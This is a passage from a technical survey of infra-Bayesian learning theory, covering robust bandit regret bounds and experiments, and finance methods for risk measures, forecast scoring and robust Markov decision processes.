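For example, the entropic formula with γ = 1 gave a value of 0.380 to a fair coin that pays 0 or 1. If the coin really pays 0 with probability 0.6, the penalty is 0.020, so the bound is 0.360 and the true expected payoff is 0.4. If it pays 0 with probability 0.9, the bound drops to 0.012 and the true expected payoff is 0.1. If it always pays 0, the bound is −0.313, which is useless because the payoff is never negative.

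This guarantee gives every infradistribution a meaning in terms of results, but we can't infer from it whether the functional expresses a belief or an attitude, because the bound holds whatever the agent's reasons for using the functional. For example, the agent who is certain that the coin has probability 6/13 would still get at least 3 on average from (0, 10) if the probability were really 0.3, a possibility it never considered.

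It is also unclear what should determine a non-crisp set. Evidence can count against a crisp set. For example, a long run of tosses that averages 0.8 all but refutes the interval [0.3, 0.6]. But in the entropic example, every possible bias of the coin has a finite penalty, so no run of tosses contradicts the infradistribution. Kosoy's answer doesn't include a rule for choosing the penalties.

The solution proposed in the discussion for the odd bits was to give the agent several hypotheses. One can leave the odd bits unrestricted while another makes 1 more likely. A good policy then occasionally bets on 1 and stops if it keeps losing. Kosoy's defence of worst-case reasoning also relied on learning. If an agent can learn a class of hypotheses, then in the limit where it cares about the distant future, it gets at least the utility that any true hypothesis guarantees. She said best-case reasoning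 has no comparable guarantee.

### Regret against a guaranteed value

Most of the results concern *multi-armed bandits*. In each round a learner picks one of several options, called arms, and sees what that arm yields but not what the others would have. In Kosoy's version, which she first called imprecise bandits and later robust bandits, each hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to every arm. After the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm, and the outcome is drawn from it. The adversary can change its choice from round to round and respond to the past.

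The guaranteed value of an arm is the lower expectation of its reward. Let V\* be the largest guaranteed value of any arm under the true hypothesis. The *regret* after T rounds is

T × V\* − the learner's expected total reward

If the regret grows like √T, the learner's average reward falls short of V\* by at most about 1/√T, up to a constant factor.

This is a modest target. Suppose arm 1 pays 1 with a probability in [0.3, 0.7] and arm 2 with a probability in [0.4, 0.8], as in one of the experiments by Aryal and colleagues. Then V\* is 0.4. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 in every round, a learner that always plays arm 2 earns 400 in 1,000 rounds and has no regret in this sense, although arm 1 would have earned 700. The usual theory of adversarial bandits measures regret against the best fixed arm in hindsight, which here would be 300.

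In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) cite a family of multi-step problems in which regret against the best fixed choice grows exponentially with the number of steps. They also point out that several hypotheses can be true at once. Low regret on all of them means the learner gets about as much reward as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If the class also contains the hypothesis that arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability exactly 0.7, and this is true, a learner with low regret must eventually get about 0.7 per round.

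### Learning linear constraints

Kosoy's thesis uses a traffic-light problem to illustrate a hypothesis that describes only part of the environment. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The expected traffic on the third road and the expected total number of beach and cinema trips are unknown constants. The split between the two destinations is unrestricted and may even depend on the lights. The learner has to discover the two constants and choose light timings that keep waiting times low for the worst split.

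The theorem needs four assumptions. Each credal set restricts only the expected outcome, it does so through linear equations, the reward is convex in the outcome and doesn't change too steeply, and finitely many unknown numbers describe the hypotheses. The algorithm, called IUCB, works in cycles:

1. Among the hypotheses that are still plausible, take the one with the highest guaranteed value and find its best arm.
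2. Play that arm repeatedly until the average outcome excludes a large enough part of the plausible set.
3. Remove the excluded hypotheses and start again.

Optimism works here because the true hypothesis remains in the plausible set with high probability, so the highest guaranteed value in the set is at least V\*. If the arm earns that much, the learner has no regret. If it earns clearly less, the average outcome contradicts the optimistic hypothesis, so the set shrinks.

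The regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The coefficient grows with the number of unknowns. It also grows as the equations become nearly tangent to the edge of the outcome space, because a small error in an equation can then greatly change which outcomes it allows. Kosoy proved that some dependence on both is unavoidable. The regret is logarithmic in T if there is a positive *gap*, meaning that any hypothesis that would lead the learner to a worse arm predicts clearly different outcomes for that arm.

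Inequalities are much harder to learn than equations. In the limiting case of one of Kosoy's lower bounds, the arms are directions x in D-dimensional space, the expected outcome y is a point in the unit ball, and the reward is x · y. Each hypothesis names a direction u and allows every y with u · y ≤ 1/2. Its best arm is −u, which guarantees a reward of −1/2. An adversary can answer each x with the outcome −cx, where c is slightly above 1/2. The hypothesis allows this outcome unless x is almost exactly −u, so each answer rules out only the directions u very close to −x. The number of arms needed to rule out every direction grows exponentially with D. The regret over T rounds is at least of order T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is T^0.8 when D = 11.

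The interval [0.3, 0.6] for a coin is also a pair of inequalities, so it falls outside the linear theory when the learner sees only the toss. This causes no problem when there are finitely many arms, because algorithms for adversarial bandits compete with the best fixed arm, and that arm earns at least V\* per round on average.

### General credal sets

Appel and Kosoy allowed hypotheses to assign arbitrary credal sets to actions. They adapted the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for hypotheses that assign a single distribution to each action. A good action either earns nearly the guaranteed value or helps distinguish the hypotheses. The coefficient measures how much regret the learner must accept against hypotheses that are hard to distinguish from its current estimate. With credal sets, this comparison is one-sided. A hypothesis is hard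 to rule out if the estimated distributions lie almost inside its sets, even when those sets are much larger.

Estimation is also harder than usual because an estimate can be consistent with the true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the reward is always 0.8, and the learner estimates 0.9. The estimate fits the hypothesis, but the learner will keep overrating the arm. Appel and Kosoy therefore built an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits when the estimate conflicts with that hypothesis, and an extra pessimistic bettor profits when the estimate exaggerates the reward. The estimator sets its prices so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, which means that no bettor can profit forever and neither error can persist.

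If the estimates are good enough and the coefficient falls at least as fast as some power of the permitted error, the regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. If the coefficient falls more slowly than every power, no algorithm achieves this. The upper and lower bounds on regret can differ. When the coefficient falls like the square root of the error, for example, the upper bound grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound like √T.

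The theory applies to multi-step problems in which nature chooses each transition from a credal set. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the regret over T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3), but one of its factors of H came from scaling rewards differently. With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only after about S⁷A episodes, or 40 million for 10 states and 4 actions. The algorithm is not computationally efficient.

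### Learning in polynomial time

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026) gives the first efficient algorithm for linear robust bandits with infinitely many arms. The arms and the possible expected outcomes form Euclidean balls, and the constraints are linear equations in both. The regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, the best possible rate because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. According to the paper's AI disclosure, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved the bound from T^(2/3) to √T.

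The learner scores each arm by

min over expected outcomes y of [reward of x and y + λ × penalty of x and y]

where the penalty is small for outcomes similar to those already seen, and λ is a parameter. It plays the arm with the highest score until the average outcome becomes too surprising, and then updates the penalties. Finding the best arm means maximizing a minimum, which is usually hard. Convex duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, so the learner solves one maximization problem, and a known algorithm does this in polynomial time.

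The score resembles the penalty formula for convex risk measures, although the smallest penalty isn't zero. So penalties appear in the learner's calculations even though every hypothesis is a credal set.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as using a simplex as the outcome space (the natural way to represent finitely many outcomes and their probabilities) or letting the arms form a general polytope. In these cases, even a learner that knows the true hypothesis can't find the best arm efficiently. In another example, finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

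### Comparison with Peng's law of large numbers

Peng's law of large numbers covers a single arm with a fixed credal set and places its long-run average between the lower and upper means. A regret bound concerns only the lower end of this interval, but it holds for every finite T and for a learner that chooses among many arms without knowing their credal sets at the start. With one arm there is nothing to learn, and the regret is never positive.

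The proofs of the regret bounds use a finite version of the same idea. If the learner plays an arm n times, the average outcome is probably within about 1/√n of an expected outcome that the true hypothesis allows, whatever the adversary does. An average much further than that from every expected outcome a hypothesis allows is therefore evidence against that hypothesis.

A learner can also act well without estimating the set. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* points out that if the adversary never uses some of the allowed outcomes, the learner can't discover them but doesn't need to.

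### Sets of labels

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) removed probabilities. Each hypothesis assigns a set of allowed labels to every instance. In a Python file that begins with "2=", for example, the next character must be "=", but after "2==" many characters are possible. The learner predicts a set of labels and makes a mistake if this set excludes the actual label or includes one that the true hypothesis forbids. A set of labels is equivalent to the credal set of all distributions on those labels.

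Up to logarithmic factors, the smallest achievable number of mistakes over N rounds is bounded, of order √N or of order N, depending on the class of hypotheses. In ordinary online learning, it is either bounded or of order N. Partial hypotheses can also force many mistakes in small classes. Suppose the label can be 0 or 1 at all but one of n instances, and must be 1 at the remaining one, which the learner doesn't know. An ordinary learner with n hypotheses can make at most about log₂ n mistakes, but here the learner may have to make n − 1. If it predicts {0, 1} everywhere, it makes a mistake every time the special instance appears and never finds out. If it predicts {1} at each instance until it sees a 0 there, it makes one mistake at each of the other n − 1 instances.

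Two papers use similar hypotheses. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies learners that must name one label when several may be acceptable, including when the feedback never shows whether their own label was acceptable. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) bounds the number of mistakes in a setting of this kind and applies the result to sequence prediction.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

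None of these theorems requires hypotheses more general than credal sets, and the linear ones use an even narrower class. Kosoy has remarked that it isn't clear which infradistributions agents need. The May 2026 experiments by Aryal and colleagues do use a-measures with constants. Their agents begin with ordinary distributions, combined through classical and Knightian mixtures, and the constants arise when they update.

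The first test confirmed that, in four ordinary two-armed bandits, an infra-Bayesian agent with a single a-measure behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses.

The second test used the arms with probabilities in [0.3, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.8]. Neither the infra-Bayesian agent nor the Bayesian agents learned anything. The infra-Bayesian agent always played arm 2, which has a worst-case regret of 0.3 per round against the better arm, compared with 0.5 for always playing arm 1. But the Bayesian agents had priors concentrated on single corners of the allowed region, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

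The third test was Newcomb's problem. An open box holds $1, and a closed box holds $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the closed box. The agent took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is optimal. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so this result comes from evaluating whole policies and doesn't test worst-case reasoning about an unknown distribution.

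In the fourth test, one arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better-looking arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used a Knightian mixture of safe and risky worlds, while the Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to risky ones. The table shows regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world. The Bayesian agents in the table are greedy, so they always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

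| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

With the wrong prior, a Bayesian agent that explored by Thompson sampling did hardly better than the greedy one, with a median regret of 595.2. With the right prior, the greedy Bayesian agent matched the infra-Bayesian agent in risky worlds and did far better in safe ones. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is therefore that it needs no prior for the risky worlds, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's.

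The numbers are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which the infra-Bayesian agent usually played the worse arm 99 times when the world was safe. That arm behaves the same way in safe and risky worlds, so playing it gives no evidence about the trap. The agent's play is not a mistake when judged by the value guaranteed in risky worlds.

Aryal and colleagues list several limits: finite outcomes, no states that carry over between rounds, small hypothesis classes, and regret that still grows linearly. The baselines were also all Bayesian. Without a baseline that uses credal sets and an older update rule, the experiments can't show whether the constants in the a-measures made any difference.

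## Methods that finance offers for estimating and computing

The infra-Bayesian agents that Aryal and colleagues built store beliefs as lists of a-measures and compare whole policies, which works only for small problems. Banks apply risk measures to portfolios with thousands of positions, and researchers in finance and operations research have developed methods to compute these measures, estimate them from data and plan with them. Most of these methods need a reference distribution or a special kind of credal set, and an infra-Bayesian agent may have neither.

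### Computing a worst case with one threshold

The dual formula for expected shortfall takes the largest expected loss over all distributions that give no outcome more than 1/α times its model probability. Checking every corner of this set quickly becomes impractical. At α = 1/2, four equally likely outcomes give 6 corners, and 20 outcomes give 184,756. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that it is enough to minimize over a single number t:

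ES(f) = min over t of [−t + (1/α) P(max(t − f, 0))]

The last term is the expected amount by which the payoff falls below t under the model P. For the four equally likely payoffs −8, 0, 4 and 8 at α = 1/2:

| Threshold t | Expected amount below t | Value of the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −8 | 0 | 8 |
| −4 | 1 | 6 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 7 | 6 |

The minimum is 4, at t = 0 (and at every other threshold up to 4), which matches the octahedron calculation.

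To see why this works, take any t and any Q that respects the caps. Then

Q(−f) = −t + Q(t − f) ≤ −t + Q(max(t − f, 0)) ≤ −t + (1/α) P(max(t − f, 0))

Every t gives an upper bound on the worst expected loss. The bound is exact when t is the α-quantile of the payoff, because some Q then weights every payoff below t as heavily as the cap allows and puts the remaining probability on t itself.

For one fixed payoff, sorting the outcomes is as easy as using the formula, but the formula becomes useful when the agent has to choose a policy. Finding the policy with the best worst case normally means maximizing a minimum, but here the agent can maximize t − (1/α) P(max(t − f, 0)) over the policy and t together. If the payoff is concave in the policy's parameters, the whole problem is concave too. An average over samples can replace P.

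The same trick computes the infra-Bayesian update without writing down any a-measures. Setting the payoff to g outside the observed event adds one term to the formula, and that term depends only on t. For example, suppose α = 1/2 and there are four equally likely outcomes. The agent learns that the fourth did not happen, and the other three have payoffs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. With g = 0, the best threshold is 0.2 and the completed payoff has value 0.1, which normalizes to 0.2. With g = 1, the best threshold is 0.4 and the value is 0.3, which normalizing leaves unchanged.

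For some penalties, computing the value also reduces to optimizing over a single number. For example, the entropic value −log P(e^(−f)) is the maximum over t of t + 1 − P(e^(t − f)).

The method doesn't carry over to every infradistribution. Fröhlich and Williamson (2022), in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, report a general version of the formula. In terms of payoffs, if a functional v takes the smallest value over a set of measures of any mass, then the maximum over t of t + v(f − t) is the smallest value over the measures in that set with mass 1. In Kosoy's betting example, v(x, y) = min(3x, y), and the only such measure makes outcome 1 certain. The formula therefore returns y, and an agent using it would stake all its money instead of half.

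An arbitrary credal set doesn't come with a one-number formula either, and the efficient bandit algorithm of October 2026 also depends on a special geometry. Even with a suitable set, sampling is inefficient at small α. At the 1% level, only about 10 of every 1,000 samples fall in the tail that determines the answer.

### Describing a belief by a model and a spectrum

A credal set on a million outcomes can be extremely complicated. Law-invariant risk measures require only a reference distribution and a rule for weighting outcomes by rank. A *spectral risk measure* sorts the outcomes from worst to best and averages the losses with weights that never increase in that order. With weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the payoffs −8, 0, 4 and 8 have risk 3.2 + 0 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.6.

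Spectral measures are weighted averages of expected shortfalls. For these payoffs, the expected shortfalls at levels 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 are 8, 4, 4/3 and −1. Averaging them with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 also gives 1.6.

Shigeo Kusuoka proved in 2001 that every law-invariant coherent risk measure with the Fatou property is the largest value over some set of such mixtures. An example is the *Dutch risk measure*, which replaces every loss below the expected loss with the expected loss and then averages. It equals the largest value, over all levels s, of a mixture with weight 1 − s on the expected loss and s on the expected shortfall at level s. For the four payoffs, the largest value is at s = 1/2, which gives 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 4 = 1.5.

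Kusuoka's theorem requires a probability space without atoms, meaning that every event of positive probability can be split into smaller events of positive probability. Suppose there are only two outcomes, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. No two different payoffs have the same distribution, so every risk measure is law-invariant, including one that depends only on the loss in the second outcome. That measure assigns risk 0 to a loss of 3 in the first outcome and 0 in the second. Every mixture of expected shortfalls assigns it at least the expected loss, which is 1, so the theorem's representation fails here.

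Fröhlich and Williamson study how far a law-invariant coherent measure is determined by φ(s), the upper probability it gives to an event of model probability s. Usually more than one measure has the same φ. For example, φ(s) = 2s − s² for both the Dutch measure and the spectral measure that averages the worse of two independent draws. For our four payoffs, the Dutch measure gives a risk of 1.5 and the spectral measure gives 2.25. They show that, for any given φ, the spectral measure is the most cautious. For expected shortfall, φ determines the whole measure.

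They also describe the least cautious functional with a given φ when cash invariance is not required. For nonnegative losses, it is the maximum over s of φ(s) times the expected shortfall at level s. Since φ(s) is at most 1 and φ(1) = 1, applying this functional to the amount by which a payoff falls below 1 gives a cohomogeneous infradistribution, at least when φ isn't too steep at zero. With φ(s) = 2s − s², four equally likely payoffs of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are worth about 0.44, compared with 0.36 under the spectral measure and a mean of 0.56. One model and one function can therefore also specify a belief that isn't crisp.

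A law-invariant valuation cannot model an agent that treats known and unknown odds differently. Suppose an agent faces Ellsberg's 90-ball urn and a roulette wheel with known odds, and values a bet on the wheel at its stated probability of winning. If the agent's valuation is law-invariant under some reference distribution P, a bet on black must be worth P(black), the value of a wheel bet with the same odds. The values of bets on red, black and yellow must therefore add up to 1, but the agent's lower expectations for them are 1/3, 0 and 0.

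One method takes the worst case of a risk measure over a set of models. *Risk measures under model uncertainty* (2022) gives conditions under which a single distribution, such as a prior-weighted mixture of the models, can replace the set. One set of conditions requires that a model which rules out fewer events never gives a lower risk, and that two models which rule out the same events give the same risk. Expected shortfall does not meet these requirements, because coins with p = 0.3 and p = 0.6 rule out the same events but have different shortfalls. These conditions also require one distribution that dominates all the others, which excludes the volatility models behind G-expectation.

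### Scoring forecasts of risk

An agent that learns a risk measure from data needs a way to tell good estimates from bad ones. For the mean, squared error does this, because the true mean minimizes the expected squared error. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, call a quantity *elicitable* if its true value uniquely minimizes the expected value of some scoring function. Quantiles, including value at risk, are elicitable under mild conditions, but expected shortfall is not.

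To see why, consider a sure payoff of −4 and a payoff equally likely to be −8, 0, 4 or 8. At α = 1/2, both have expected shortfall 4. If a fair coin decides which of the two is received, the worst half of cases consists of −8 with probability 1/8 and −4 with probability 3/8, so the expected shortfall is 5. Any scoring function for expected shortfall would have to give the forecast 4 a better expected score than the forecast 5 under each of the two original distributions. The expected score under the coin toss is the average of those two expected scores, so 4 would score better there as well, even though the correct forecast is 5.

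Fissler and Ziegel proved that value at risk and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair, which refuted an earlier conjecture about such combinations. The threshold formula shows how this is possible. Let the forecast be a quantile t and a positive expected shortfall e, and let Z be −t + (1/α) max(t − f, 0), where f is the payoff that occurs. One suitable score is

log e + Z/e

For any e, the true quantile minimizes the expected value of Z, and that minimum is the expected shortfall. The score is then lowest when e equals the expected shortfall.

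In the coin-toss example, the true pair is t = −4 and e = 5, with an expected score of 2.609. The forecast (−4, 4) scores 2.636, and (0, 5) scores 2.809. So a forecast with the right expected shortfall can score worse than one with the wrong one, because its quantile is worse. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) identifies this as a limit of the joint approach, which can compare only joint estimates of the two quantities.

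Fissler and Ziegel's result extends to spectral measures built from finitely many expected shortfalls, if the forecast includes the matching quantiles. An agent could therefore fit the belief in the last example by regression. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) instead builds new measures that each have their own scoring function. These functions can be added to score several measures at once.

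*Expectiles* are both coherent and elicitable. One version accepts a position if its expected gains are at least k times its expected losses, for some fixed k ≥ 1. With k = 2, the payoffs −8, 0, 4 and 8 need capital of 0.8. *Distribution-Invariant Risk Measures, Information, and Dynamic Consistency* (Weber, 2003) studies a related mixture condition, under which a coin toss between two acceptable positions is acceptable and a coin toss between two unacceptable ones is unacceptable. Weber showed that, under technical conditions, the measures that satisfy it accept a position exactly when the expected value of some increasing function of the loss stays below a threshold. Expectiles and the entropic measure have this form. He also showed that a law-invariant measure needs the mixture condition if it is to accept today whatever it will certainly accept tomorrow, and reject today whatever it will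 certainly reject tomorrow.

All these scores assume that the data come from a single distribution whose features the forecaster is trying to report. If nature can pick a new distribution from a credal set in each round, we can't tell from the average score whether the forecaster reported the right set.

### Scoring sets of distributions

Scoring the set itself is difficult. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove that only a constant score gives a truthful report at least as high an expected score as any other report under every distribution in the forecaster's set. This is in line with several earlier impossibility theorems.

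The reason, in outline, is as follows. A forecaster who knows nothing has the set of all distributions, including those that make one outcome certain. For that forecaster, the vacuous report must score at least as well as any other report on every outcome. But a forecaster with the interval [0.3, 0.6] must do at least as well by reporting that interval as by giving the vacuous report. Both requirements can hold only if the two reports always receive the same score.

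Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by including the decision-maker who will use the forecast. After the forecaster reports an interval, the decision-maker draws a random weight, takes the weighted average of the interval's ends, acts on the resulting probability and pays the forecaster a share of the proceeds. When reporting, the forecaster knows the distribution of the weight but not its value. If the forecaster averages the ends of its own interval in the same way, only a truthful report leads to the best action for every weight.

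The scheme fails for an infra-Bayesian forecaster, because a worst-case reasoner doesn't mix its own interval in this way. Suppose the score is squared error and the forecaster's true interval is [0.3, 0.6]. Reporting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 whatever happens. Any other report gives an expected loss above 0.25 if the true probability is 0.5, which the interval allows. To minimize its worst-case expected loss, the forecaster therefore reports the single number 0.5, which hides its uncertainty.

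Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, found that this effect is general. They assume that the data come from a set of distributions, and they judge a forecast by the worst expected loss of the actions it recommends. Reporting the true set is never worse than reporting anything else. But if the loss function is fixed and the best action is unique, reporting only the distribution in the set that is hardest to predict is just as good. The full set is needed when the forecaster doesn't know the loss function, because for every other forecast there is some loss function under which the true set does strictly better.

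They define calibration separately, by analogy with insurance. A forecast implies a worst expected loss for the action it recommends, which is like the premium an insurer would charge to cover that loss. The forecast is calibrated if this premium just covers the expected loss under the worst distribution. The best-scoring forecast is calibrated when there is a single true distribution, but with a set of distributions it can imply too low a premium. Updating each distribution separately by Bayes' rule gives forecasts that are calibrated for every loss function but may recommend worse actions.

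One experiment used survey data to predict whether a person has a job, treating each of the 50 US states as a separate distribution. Wrongly predicting "no job" gave a loss of 0.7, and wrongly predicting "job" gave a loss of 0.3. Training a separate model for each state and reporting all 50 predictions as a set gave a worst-state test loss of 0.127. A single model trained for the worst state, under nearly the same loss function, had a lower worst-state loss of 0.105. Across the datasets and loss functions, however, the set-valued forecast almost never understated its loss, while the other methods sometimes understated theirs by a lot.

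Unlike the calibrated rule, the infra-Bayesian update gives up calibration to keep the original plan's ranking of actions. In Ellsberg's urn with g = 1, it values a bet on black at 2/3 after "not yellow", although the urn may contain no black balls, in which case the bet is worth nothing. The 2/3 is therefore suitable for ranking actions under the original plan but not for use as a premium. Testing an infra-Bayesian agent by the calibration of its updated values would penalize it for lacking a property that the update is not designed to have.

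Calibration also can't be the only test. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls interval forecasts calibrated if the number of events that occur is between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. A hundred forecasts of [0.3, 0.6] pass if between 30 and 60 events happen, but a hundred forecasts of [0, 1] always pass. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, proposed scores that average two kinds of error, accepting bets that turn out bad and failing to accept bets that turn out good, but someone still has to decide how to balance them. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) gives a practical procedure for eliciting a similar trade-off in classification, and describes the closest work on scoring credal sets as mainly theoretical.

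### Planning over many steps

A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. Andrzej Ruszczyński's *Risk-averse dynamic programming for Markov decision processes* (2010) replaced the expected value of the next state by a risk measure. In terms of payoffs, the value V of a state s satisfies

V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ L(V)]

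where r is the reward, γ < 1 discounts the future, and L is a lower expectation over next states that may depend on s and a. By the duality theorem, L(V) is the smallest expected value of V over a credal set of next-state distributions. This makes the equation identical to the one for *robust* Markov decision processes, in which an adversary picks each transition from a set. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, had published that theory in 2005.

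Suppose a working machine earns 1 per period if run hard and 0.6 if run gently, and its chance of breaking for good each period is 0.15 if run hard and 0.05 if run gently. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the expected value is 4.26 for running it hard and 4.14 for running it gently. An agent that applies expected shortfall at level 1/2 to each step doubles both chances of breaking. It values running the machine hard at 2.70 and running it gently at 3.16, so it runs the machine gently. An agent that knows only that the chances are at most 0.3 and 0.1, and evaluates each policy by its worst case, gets the same values.

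When L is easy to compute, we can solve the equation by starting with any guess for V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Changing V by at most d changes L(V) by at most d, so each round multiplies the error by at most γ.

An infra-Bayesian agent could replace r + γL(V) with h(r + γV), using a different infradistribution h for each state and action. Convergence is still guaranteed if h is C-additive or 1-Lipschitz. But if h has a Lipschitz constant of 3, as in Kosoy's betting example or the updated urn with g = 0, the same argument guarantees convergence only when γ is below 1/3.

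The main limitation is rectangularity, which means the adversary picks the distribution for each state and action without regard to its other choices. Suppose a task has two stages, which succeed with probabilities θ and 1 − θ, where θ is an unknown constant in [0.3, 0.6]. The chance that both succeed is at least 0.21. A rectangular model lets θ be 0.3 in the first stage and 0.6 in the second, which lowers the bound to 0.12. If general sets of distributions are allowed, even evaluating a given policy is NP-hard in the worst case.

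Learning has the same effect, because an agent with a prior over several robust Markov decision processes has a belief that usually isn't rectangular. Its update depends on g, the payoff its plan would have earned on other histories, and that payoff isn't available when backward recursion reaches a state. Comparing whole policies is impractical beyond a few steps. With two actions and a binary observation after each, there are 128 deterministic policies for three steps and about 2.1 billion for five. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for learning robust Markov decision processes isn't computationally efficient either.

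The threshold formula partly avoids the need for rectangularity. To maximize its average total reward in the worst fraction α of cases, an agent fixes t at the start and minimizes the expected amount by which the total falls below t. This is an ordinary planning problem if the state includes the reward earned so far, and the agent then searches over t. Because t stays fixed, the agent keeps to its original plan when it receives new information, as an infra-Bayesian agent does. The method still requires a reference model of the transitions, and it covers only the sets that expected shortfall generates.
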